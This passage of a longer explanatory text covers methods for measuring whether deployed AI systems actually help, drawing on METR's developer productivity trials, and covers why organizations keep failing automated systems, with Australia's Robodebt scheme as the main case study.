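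Horwitz and colleagues limit the ethical problem by preferring programs that cannot reach everyone. The community health workers, for example, had been enrolling only 7% of eligible patients, so randomization changed which patients got help without changing the number helped. The team leaves questions about a treatment's safety or effectiveness to formal clinical trials. Patients cannot opt out of the team's tests, which the hospital's review board classified as quality improvement instead of research. The lack of an opt-out is easier to defend for a reminder letter than for software that influences who gets treated.

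NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* has completed 47 trials with 16 departments. Most of the trials it lists concern messages and alerts, but one tested a predictive model for COVID-19. Showing clinicians the model's risk scores was safe but did not shorten hospital stays.

### Switching the system off for a while

A holdout works poorly when a system changes how a whole team works, for instance by deciding the order of everyone's tasks. The organization can instead switch the system off for everyone for short periods. The retailer would pair up the coming weeks and toss a coin to decide which week of each pair runs without the assistant. It would then compare the weeks, ignoring the first day or two after each switch. Callers at NYU Langone similarly alternated between two phone scripts by the week, because changing scripts between calls confused them.

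Switch-off tests need more time than you would expect from their number of cases, because results also vary from week to week for unrelated reasons. Suppose this variation is about two percentage points in the share of problems solved. After ten weeks on and ten weeks off, the retailer has 200,000 contacts but can reliably detect only gaps of nearly three points or more. A 5% holdout could detect a gap of about 1.3 points in the same 20 weeks, because both of its groups go through the same weeks.

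The test also assumes that effects do not carry over. Agents who have relied on the assistant for a year may need a month to get back into practice, so results from a week without it would reflect their lack of practice more than the assistant's value. Switching the system off only once is an even weaker test, because it is a before-and-after comparison in reverse. When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, the pandemic was changing much else in the hospital.

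A randomized trial of a medical alert is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the alert helps, because switching off one that probably saves lives would be wrong. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* suggests using *silent mode*, in which the model keeps running but doctors cannot see its output, as a control. A hospital could randomly choose which wards see the alerts. In the other wards, the silent scores identify the patients who would have set off an alert, so researchers can compare only patients whose care the alert could have changed. If these are a tenth of all patients, the trial needs roughly a tenth as many patients in total as one that compares everyone.

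### Staggered rollout

An organization about to introduce a system can create a comparison group with little extra work by introducing it in stages. The retailer puts its ten support teams in random order and gives the assistant to one more team each month. Teams still waiting serve as the comparison group. Since every team gets the assistant eventually, this raises fewer ethical objections than a holdout, though a useful system takes longer to reach everyone.

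Some teams were always better than others, so the analyst compares changes instead of levels, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If one team goes from 66% to 68% after getting the assistant, while a team still waiting for it goes from 64% to 69%, the estimated effect is (68 − 66) − (69 − 64) = −3 percentage points. The method assumes that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Randomizing the order in which teams get the assistant makes this more plausible, especially with many teams.

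In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) applied this method to 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review was the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so some might have done so just as they were growing for other reasons.

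A staggered rollout loses its comparison group when the last team gets the system, which is its main weakness for detecting quiet failure. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews studies that infer the use of AI from traces in code, some of which found a large initial gain that faded after a few months. A retailer that stopped comparing after the rollout would record the gain but miss the fading. To keep a comparison group, it could leave one or two randomly chosen teams without the assistant, or later withdraw it from a few teams in random order.

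### Blind review of sampled cases

When an organization cannot withhold a system from anyone, it can still ask people to do some of the same work separately. The retailer picks 200 incoming questions at random and has agents answer them without seeing the assistant's replies. Customers still receive the assistant's replies. An experienced reviewer then sees both answers to each question, in random order and without labels, and decides which would more likely solve the problem. A second reviewer repeats some of the comparisons to show how much the verdicts depend on the reviewer.

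If the reviewer prefers the assistant's answer in 90 of the 200 pairs (45%), the plausible range is 38% to 52%, so the assistant may be slightly worse than the agents or just as good. At 15 minutes a pair, the review takes 50 hours, in addition to the agents' time.

This method assumes that reviewers can recognize a good answer and cannot tell whether a person or the AI wrote it. AI answers often have a recognizable style, so the company can ask reviewers to guess the source and see how often they are right. Because strangers read customers' messages, someone should first remove personal details to protect customers' privacy. The main limitation is that reviewers judge the answer, not what happened next. A polite and correct explanation of how to return a parcel looks good even if the link in it is broken. As with the insurer's random checks of unflagged claims, the review is more convincing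 when someone also finds out the real outcome.

### METR's trials with programmers

All these designs need people who are willing and able to work without the system. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, lost many of those people between two trials of programming tools.

The original trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5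 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers could estimate task times reasonably well, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

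The forecasts also made the result more accurate. In the raw figures, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues could correct for this because the developers had estimated each task's difficulty before the coin flip. A retailer can similarly adjust for anything it knows about customers before they make contact.

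Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from developers who knew large, mature projects extremely well, and expected better tools to change the result. The slowdown was measured in early 2025 and should not be used to judge current tools.

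In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

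The new estimates point towards a speedup, although both intervals include zero. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that AI helped most. More developers now refused to take part, since they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how long any one task had taken.

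A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose 100 tasks would each take two hours without AI. With AI, 60 of them still take two hours and the other 40 take one, so AI saves 20% of the time. If developers hold back 30 of those 40, the trial measures only the remaining 70 tasks. These take 140 hours without AI and 130 with it, a saving of about 7%.

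An outside analysis of METR's data suggests that AI's effect on speed differed between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly kept tasks of that kind out of the trial, its estimate of the average benefit would have been too low.

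### How dependence removes the comparison group

Any organization can lose the ability to work without its AI system. At first, staff can manage without it because they did so last month. A year later some have left, others are out of practice, and the old forms and procedures may be gone. The work also changes, as people take on tasks they would never have attempted without AI. If the retailer has dismissed most of its agents, it may not be able to serve even a 5% holdout properly.

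People's refusal to work without a system is also weak evidence that it helps, because they can be as wrong about its effect as the developers in METR's original trial were. METR's second trial suggests that many of the later refusals were justified, but a manager who sees only the refusals cannot tell whether they are justified.

### What can replace it

METR has since tried several substitutes, each with a weakness. The cheapest is to ask people. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The difference is plausible because AI makes it easy to do things that were never worth doing by hand. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and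 AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. Their measured speed is then 3.9 times as high (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if nobody needs the website.

Even the lower figures deserve caution, as do the minutes British civil servants said they saved. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

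Logs of people's work with AI avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that tasks done with Claude Code went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because the logs cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, including some they might not have done without it.

Another approach is to start from total output and use a model to work out AI's share. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, began with Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take a share β of their time, code output rises by a factor M, and nothing else speeds up, then under a standard economic assumption a researcher's total output rises by:

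U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives 2.8. But AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's original trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without it. Correcting for a factor of 1.8 would lower the estimate to about 2.1. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Lines of code are a proxy measure, so the formula cannot show whether the extra code was useful.

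METR later examined Anthropic's progress directly. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that worked without AI, so it compared progress before and after, correcting for factors such as growth in computing power. Outsiders cannot check much of this work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

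The most recent substitute restores randomization by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants could not hold back tasks they disliked because the task was fixed. But the pilot compared one model with another, so it cannot show how much either improves on working without AI.

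Companies can use the same method when a vendor releases an update, by keeping some randomly chosen customers on the old version. This would reveal an update that makes things worse, but it would miss an outside change that affects both versions equally. For example, if the retailer changes its returns policy and neither version has the new rules, both give the same wrong answers and the comparison shows no difference.

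Measuring whether a system helps requires some people to work without it. METR suggests randomly taking AI tools away from some survey participants for a month, so that people think harder about what the tools are worth to them. An employer could use the same kind of lottery to measure results, paying volunteers for the inconvenience and giving those who lose the tools a few weeks to get used to working without them again. Volunteers might be the people who need AI least, so the analyst should compare those who lose it in the lottery only with volunteers who keep it.

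A holdout is easier to start at launch, while everyone can still do the work without the assistant. The agents who serve the retailer's 500 held-out customers each week then stay in practice, so the retailer still has a working alternative to compare with the assistant.

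## Why organizations keep systems that are failing

A holdout can show a retailer that its chat assistant leaves customers without help, but the assistant will keep running until someone decides to stop it, and often nobody does. Sometimes nobody knows that the system is failing. In other cases an employee or customer knows, but the people who could act never hear about it or don't listen. Sometimes the people in charge know and keep the system running anyway. Better measurement solves the problem only when ignorance is the cause.

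### When nobody knows

Staff can hide a system's faults by doing their own work well. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) mentions social workers who override their AI call-screening tools to make the final outcomes fairer.

Suppose software sorts 1,000 benefit applications a week and gets 100 wrong, of which staff catch 80. A year later it gets 200 wrong, but staff have learned to distrust it and catch 180. In both years 20 wrong decisions a week reach the public, so a manager who measures outcomes sees no change. But at 15 minutes per correction, staff now spend 45 hours a week correcting errors instead of 20. The manager could notice this by counting corrections, but people who fix small errors all day seldom record them. If the steady results persuade her that the software needs less checking, and she moves half the checkers elsewhere, about 110 wrong decisions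 a week will reach the public.

Divided responsibility can hide a failure too. At the broadband company with the outdated assistant, the IT department knows that the software is running, the head of support knows the deflection rate, and the sales team knows that more customers are leaving. Each has an innocent explanation for what they see. The sales team, for example, may blame a competitor's prices. Someone would have to put the three facts together to see the failure, and nobody has that job.

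A vendor could notice a failing system more easily than a customer could because it sees many customers at once, but it has little reason to warn them. Johnson and colleagues describe how Palo Alto dropped its contract with PredPol, which sold crime prediction software, while dozens of other American cities kept theirs. Many of these contracts became known only through public records requests, so a police department with doubts about the software could not easily find others to ask. Vendors may also escape the cost of failure. When Arkansas lost a court case over an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, the state paid the whole settlement.

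### When someone knows but is not heard

*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) distinguishes the *mum effect*, in which people conceal bad news from their superiors, from the *deaf effect*, in which superiors receive bad news but ignore it or heavily discount it.

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, after experiments in which people passed on good news to a stranger more readily than bad news. Employees have more to lose than those participants did. Keil and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Harrison and Harrell (1993) in which people were more likely to continue a questionable project if they believed that only they knew its prospects and that stopping it would damage their reputation and career. The experiment measured decisions, not reports, but the two are connected because a manager who reports bad prospects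 can no longer continue the project unnoticed.

Even a mild mum effect compounds in a large organization. If a warning has to pass through four managers, and each passes it on intact 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time. A second route through four other managers would raise this to 65%, provided that the two groups don't share reasons for staying silent.

The deaf effect is harder to identify, because a manager who hears fifty complaints a month has to discount most of them. OpenAI had a similar reason when it overruled the testers who felt that its new GPT-4o was slightly off. Managers are at fault when they dismiss a warning they could easily check. Johnson and colleagues report that a woman posted on Instagram about harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. The association's vice president of communications accused her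 of lying, although staff could have tried the chatbot first. The vice president later withdrew the accusation, and the association abandoned Tessa.

### Four explanations for carrying on

*Escalation of commitment* means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. In 1992, California began building a statewide computer system for child support under a $75.5 million contract. By 1995, according to *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, the estimated cost had reached $260 million and the system was still unfinished. The state cancelled it in November 1997, after spending $100 million directly. Keil and colleagues use the case to introduce four theories of why managers escalate commitment.

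According to *self-justification theory*, people continue to prove to themselves or others that their original decision was right. In a role-playing experiment published by Barry Staw in 1976, participants divided money between two divisions of an imaginary company. They gave the most to a division they had chosen earlier when they felt personally responsible for that choice. Some later experiments under very similar conditions did not find the effect.

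*Prospect theory* holds that people who would normally avoid risks will take them to escape a loss. Imagine a hospital that has spent $1 million on a failing system. If the hospital abandons the system, it loses $1 million for certain. If it spends another $500,000, it has a 25% chance of recovering the full $1.5 million and a 75% chance of losing it all. Continuing loses more on average, $1.125 million, but it is the only option with a chance of avoiding a loss. Unlike self-justification, this temptation does not require having made the original decision, so a new manager who sees the $1 million as a loss to recover might feel it just as strongly.

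*Agency theory* concerns conflicts of interest between managers and the organizations they work for. If the owners cannot see how a project is really going, a manager whose career would suffer if it were cancelled may continue it even though the owners would want to stop it. Harrison and Harrell designed their experiment to create this situation.

*Approach-avoidance theory* treats the decision to persist or quit as depending on which forces are stronger, those that encourage persisting or those that encourage quitting. One force for persisting is the *completion effect*, in which people's motivation grows as they get closer to a goal. Software projects are especially prone to it because it is hard to tell how close they are to completion. Programmers may report that a project is 90% complete for half its duration.

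### What auditors reported

To compare these explanations, Keil and colleagues wrote to 2,231 American auditors who check companies' computer systems and projects. They chose auditors because project managers would be reluctant to discuss their own failures. They sent a random 70% a questionnaire about a project that had continued although the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected. The rest were sent the same questions about a completed project that had gone so smoothly that the auditor never thought this. In total, 579 auditors replied.

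The researchers estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. They based this on the 361 most experienced respondents, who reported escalation in 30% of all the projects they had ever worked with and in 38% of their last five (an average of 1.92). Escalation lasted 21 months on average, and in one case 21 years. Because the respondents were auditors, the estimate could be too high if companies mostly send auditors to troubled projects, or too low if companies that employ auditors manage projects better.

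These estimates cover uninformed managers as well as stubborn ones, because Keil and colleagues counted a project as escalating if anyone in the organization had the bad news, even if the person in charge had never received it.

For each theory, the researchers then built a statistical model that also accounted for project size, and they tested it on 80 projects they had set aside.

| Theory | Strongest sign in the model | Odds of escalation with this sign | Escalated projects identified | Smooth projects identified |
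|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would make the manager look bad | 3.6 times | 87% | 43% |
| Prospect theory | The manager cites past spending as a reason to continue | 4.2 times | 83% | 38% |
| Agency theory | The manager hides, distorts or softens bad news | 7.3 times | 68% | 60% |
| Approach-avoidance | The manager feels too close to the end to quit | 21 times | 72% | 81% |

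The completion effect best distinguished projects that escalated from those that didn't. Multiplying the odds by 21 would raise an even chance of escalation to 95%. Self-justification matched its overall accuracy of 75%, but this means little because about 73% of the projects had escalated, so a model that labeled every project as escalated would have been almost as accurate.

It is less clear that the completion effect *causes* escalation. Managers say "we have come too far to quit now" when somebody has suggested quitting, which would rarely happen in a smooth project, so the phrase may be a sign of trouble as much as a reason for continuing. A fairer comparison would have used troubled projects that managers stopped in time. The auditors also judged other people's motives from memory, and may have remembered them less kindly when a project went badly. Keil and colleagues warn against taking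 their results as proof that one theory is better than another, and suggest that the theories are complementary.

### From unfinished projects to systems in use

All of these projects were still under development, whereas a quiet failure happens in a system already in operation, so some of the explanations apply better than others. The completion effect should be weaker because a running system has no finish line, though a vendor can create one by promising that the next version will fix everything. Conflicts of interest still apply. The head of support who introduced the broadband assistant has as much reason to hide its decline as a project manager has to hide a delay, and can do so more easily because nobody is waiting for a delivery date.

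Research on *discontinuance*, the decision to stop using an information system, suggests that money already spent affects the decision less directly than one might expect. In a survey of senior decision makers at American and Canadian organizations, past investment did not appear to significantly weaken their intention to replace a system. *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (Furneaux and Wade, 2017), which surveyed 112 senior managers, found an indirect link. Managers were less inclined to replace a system when they thought replacement was risky, and they saw more risk when the system was complex or the organization had invested heavily in it. A company that has spent ten years connecting its billing, stock and delivery software to one system may keep it because removing it could stop deliveries, rather than because it wants to recover the money.

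The survey of American and Canadian decision makers also found that they were more likely to plan a replacement when a system lacked capabilities, had limited support or was poorly integrated with other technology. A system that is failing quietly may have none of these problems. The broadband assistant, for example, answers every question, the vendor still supports it, and it is connected to all the other systems.

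*Intensifying to Cease* (Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad, 2019) describes several self-reinforcing processes that keep an old system in place. As people get to know a system, they use it more efficiently, which makes any alternative look slow. As more people use it in the same way, coordination gets easier. People also pay less attention to a system's details the longer they work with it. This last process may matter most for quiet failure, because the employees with the most experience of a system may be the least likely to notice that it has changed.

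Mehrizi and colleagues studied four software companies that replaced the technology underlying their products. They found that companies ending a system sometimes have to strengthen parts of it for a while so that it does not collapse too early. The broadband company, for instance, might have to correct the assistant's instructions and keep the assistant running for six months while hiring and training agents. An auditor who saw only the rising budget might mistake this for escalation, unless there was also a plan with a closing date.

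### Systems kept for appearances

An organization may also keep a system because outsiders expect it to have one. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many formal structures to look proper and modern to the people they depend on. These structures may have little to do with daily work, and organizations tend to avoid evaluating them because close inspection could reveal this. The Indonesian furniture maker who was proud to have a website on his business card is a small example.

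This explanation predicts that if a bank uses a fraud model mainly to reassure its regulator, its managers will have a reason not to check how much fraud the model misses. Evidence that it misses most fraud could undermine the regulator's confidence. The prediction is hard to test because few managers would admit to such a motive and some may be unaware of it. One clue is how a manager responds to an offer of a free, confidential evaluation, which someone who wants the system to catch fraud should welcome.

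Reassurance can be a real benefit if it brings in customers or investors. But then it should appear in the business case, so the board can decide whether it is worth the price.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme, shows all three situations. Its software applied fixed rules written by people and did not learn from data. Its failure is therefore useful evidence of why an organization keeps an automated system after repeated warnings, but not evidence about machine learning. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme and published its findings in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

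Australia bases many welfare payments on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. It could get a person's employer-reported earnings for the year from the tax office, but not for each fortnight. Its Robodebt software spread this total evenly over the year, or over whatever period the employer had given. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the software treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could prove otherwise.

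Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, A$20,800 in total. She then loses her job, receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. The software spreads her income evenly over the year, which puts A$800 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified rule), it calculates that she was overpaid by A$325 a fortnight, or A$4,225. A 10% penalty brings the bill to about A$4,650, although she owes nothing.

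To avoid the debt, people had to find evidence of their earnings from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department, partly because it was writing to old addresses.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 cases a year for staff to investigate. Robodebt was meant to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little human work as possible. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly through Robodebt. The forecast treated a mismatch in the data as likely evidence of a debt, and did not account for staff having already investigated the most promising cases. It also made human checking look like a threat to the savings.

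### Warnings before and after the launch

Legal warnings came before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, while Human Services ran the payments. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, Human Services made clear in October 2014 that it would develop the proposal alone. The following month, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. But by early March, the version for the Cabinet, the government's senior ministers, said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

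The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at Human Services intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing this version of the scheme. This is a deliberate form of the mum effect. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25, 2015, without seeing the main reason to reject it.

Robodebt's software began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By the end of January 2017, it had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with. Newspapers were reporting many cases of people with wrong debts, and Australia's main welfare charity body had explained the problem with averaging to the responsible minister in writing. Although the failure was now public, the government kept the system for almost three more years.

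Ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined whether it was lawful. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of these officials had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited this report against critics from then on.

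Some people won their appeals to a tribunal because its members ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Shorten dates the first such decisions to 2016 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Human Services corrected the individual cases but kept averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal the rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, but an appeal would have made them public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

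An official can also avoid bad news by not reading it. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the person who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read an important 2017 decision against the scheme. In August 2018, an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft that this use of averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never asked for a final version.

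### How the scheme ended

The scheme ended because two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019, where the department could not keep the result private. The department recalculated the first person's debt to zero, hoping to end the case, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September, he advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the second case and announced in November that it would no longer calculate debts this way. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion in debts.

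Agency theory fits best of the four. The inquiry described public servants who went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and some of them hid what they knew. Self-justification probably played a part for ministers who had defended the scheme in public, though documents rarely prove such a motive. The completion effect explains little, because the scheme kept expanding to cover new years and was never close to finished.

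Stopping also became more expensive over time, because the government might have to refund each new debt. This gave officials a growing reason to hope that no court would rule on the question. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had acted corruptly and four had not. The commission did not recommend prosecuting the two, because much of its evidence was not admissible in a criminal court.

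Some of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address ways that warnings got lost. Publishing the rules behind automated decisions would let outside experts find errors that nobody in the department had noticed. Better channels for frontline staff would help those who knew about problems to be heard. A system for sending important tribunal rulings to senior officials would make it harder for them to say they had not known.

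### When keeping a failing system makes sense

It can be reasonable to keep a system that loses money, although Robodebt makes keeping a failing system look indefensible. Suppose a system loses 50,000 a year and would cost 120,000 to retire now, because the company would have to pay temporary staff to do the work by hand until a new system arrives. The company avoids this cost if it keeps the old system until the new one takes over. Keeping the old system is then cheaper if the replacement arrives within 120,000 / 50,000 = 2.4 years.

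The calculation depends on what the 120,000 is for. If it pays for moving old records into an archive, the company will have to spend it eventually, and waiting only adds to the losses.

| Replacement arrives after | Cost of waiting, if the replacement removes the retirement cost | Cost of waiting, if the company must pay it anyway | Cost of retiring the system now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50,000 | 170,000 | 120,000 |
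| 2 years | 100,000 | 220,000 | 120,000 |
| 3 years | 150,000 | 270,000 | 120,000 |

A series of reasonable decisions can still produce a bad result. Suppose the replacement for a failing system is always forecast to arrive in two years. Each January, the manager compares two more years of losses, 100,000, with the 120,000 it would cost to stop, and decides to wait, which is correct if the forecast is right. After four years the company has lost 200,000 and is no closer to a replacement. If earlier replacements took twice as long as planned, she should expect to wait four years and retire the system now, because four years of losses would exceed the cost of stopping.

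The 50,000 must also include losses to other people. A scheme like Robodebt can look profitable for years if the government counts the money it recovers but not the time and distress of people who owe nothing.

Uncertainty is another legitimate reason to wait. In the survey by Keil and colleagues, 23% of the projects that auditors thought should have been stopped or redirected were eventually completed and successful. Managers may have redirected some of these, but the auditors were probably wrong about others. A company that cancels projects at the first sign of trouble will lose some good ones. *Determinants of packaged software discontinuance intentions* describes a similar tradeoff for software in use, where retiring it too early can lose the owner part of the return and keeping it too long can make it a liability.

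Keeping a failing system can therefore be rational, but not when the argument for keeping it rests on money already spent. Anyone making that case also has a conflict of interest if they would lose more from stopping than the organization would.

### What makes organizations stop

Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, including some with hand-written rules. In 24 of them, at least one organization abandoned the algorithm. They identified six phases, which often overlapped or repeated. Someone discovered the algorithm or its harm, critics gathered evidence, and the criticism spread. The owner then responded, decided whether to repair or abandon the algorithm, and dealt with the aftermath.

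Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice, usually after public pressure. Independent audits and press coverage were both very effective. Oregon had spent four years testing a tool for predicting child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about it. Two weeks later, the state decided to stop. Owners were less likely to fix or abandon an algorithm when critics settled complaints with them privately.

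Consumer products were also easier to remove than software that organizations use to judge people, because those people may not know it exists. A standalone chatbot could disappear within days, but when courts struck down algorithms that decided who was eligible for care, officials had to rush to develop another process, such as training people to assess patients. Owners can reduce this problem by planning and budgeting for a fallback from the start.

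Going to court worked, but it took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care benefits spent 2,000 hours, and over $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, so they mostly studied failures with visible victims. A forecasting tool that slowly becomes useless to a furniture company will attract no protesters or journalists. For failures like this, the better evidence comes from inside companies, although it again concerns projects under development. For *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed 42 auditors about *de-escalation*, which means reducing commitment to a failing course of action. No single factor always turned a project around. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants started the change. Auditors may remember their own part especially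 well, but the result makes sense, because these people can often speak directly to the organization's leaders and usually have less to lose than the project's manager from admitting that it has failed.

*Cutting Your Losses* counts both cancelling a project and making a major change of course as de-escalation. One of its cases is Denver's new airport, where the mayor ordered a low-tech backup for a troubled automated baggage system in 1994. An organization with a failing AI system can restrict it to the tasks where it still helps. The broadband company could let its assistant answer questions about bills and send all customers with broken connections to a human agent. This is easier for the head of support to accept than a shutdown, because it doesn't require admitting that the whole purchase was a mistake.

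Even a complete shutdown leaves earlier decisions in place unless someone reviews them. Most owners in the study by Johnson and colleagues never reviewed theirs. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at applications that their hiring software had rejected, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. In Britain, however, after students protested against exam grades assigned by an algorithm, exam boards replaced all of these grades with ones based on teachers' assessments.

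## Who monitors, what the rules require and when to stop

A system that fails quietly attracts few critics or journalists, so the organization that runs it has to find the failure itself. Standards and laws could require it to check, but most deal with other problems.

### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST held workshops for its report on monitoring, AI 800-4, with 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and 157 people from its AI consortium. Rao and colleagues sorted remarks from the workshops and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories.

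| Category | What people monitor | What it would show at the broadband company |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Depends on what the company intended |
| Operations | Whether service is consistent | Nothing wrong, since the assistant answers promptly |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are good and people can understand the system | Frustrated customers, if anyone asks those who gave up |
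| Security | Attacks and misuse | Nothing wrong |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and internal rules | Nothing wrong, unless an internal rule mentions repairs |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on human flourishing | Very little, because one company's repairs are too few to register |

Functionality monitoring comes closest to catching a quiet failure, provided the company wrote down that the system was meant to increase repairs, not just answer questions. But the difficulties Rao and colleagues list under this heading, such as drift and missing ground truth, mostly concern the system's task. They also limited the report to measuring an AI system and the components it interacts with directly, which kept the work manageable but leaves out most of what happens after a customer closes the chat.

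Compliance monitoring could catch the failure indirectly. If the company had an internal rule that the assistant must lead to more repairs than agents would achieve alone, someone would have to check the repairs. Without such a written purpose, none of the six categories would reliably reveal the problem.

Participants named several gaps that a company would have to fill to notice a quiet failure. They asked whether anyone had recorded a baseline, and they wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. They lacked good ground truth, and they expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. At the broadband company, the customers who stayed silent were mostly unhappy, so surveys can be biased in either direction. Participants also worried about the streetlight effect, where a company tracks whatever is easy to measure, such as its deflection rate.

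Experts were also concerned about incentives. Vendors need customers who will pay for monitoring as an extra feature, and developers rushing to release products have little reason to look for harm. These remarks show which problems experts recognize, but not how common they are.

### What hospitals check

In a 2025 Health Affairs study, Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done the same for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*.

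*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares that survey with the next one.

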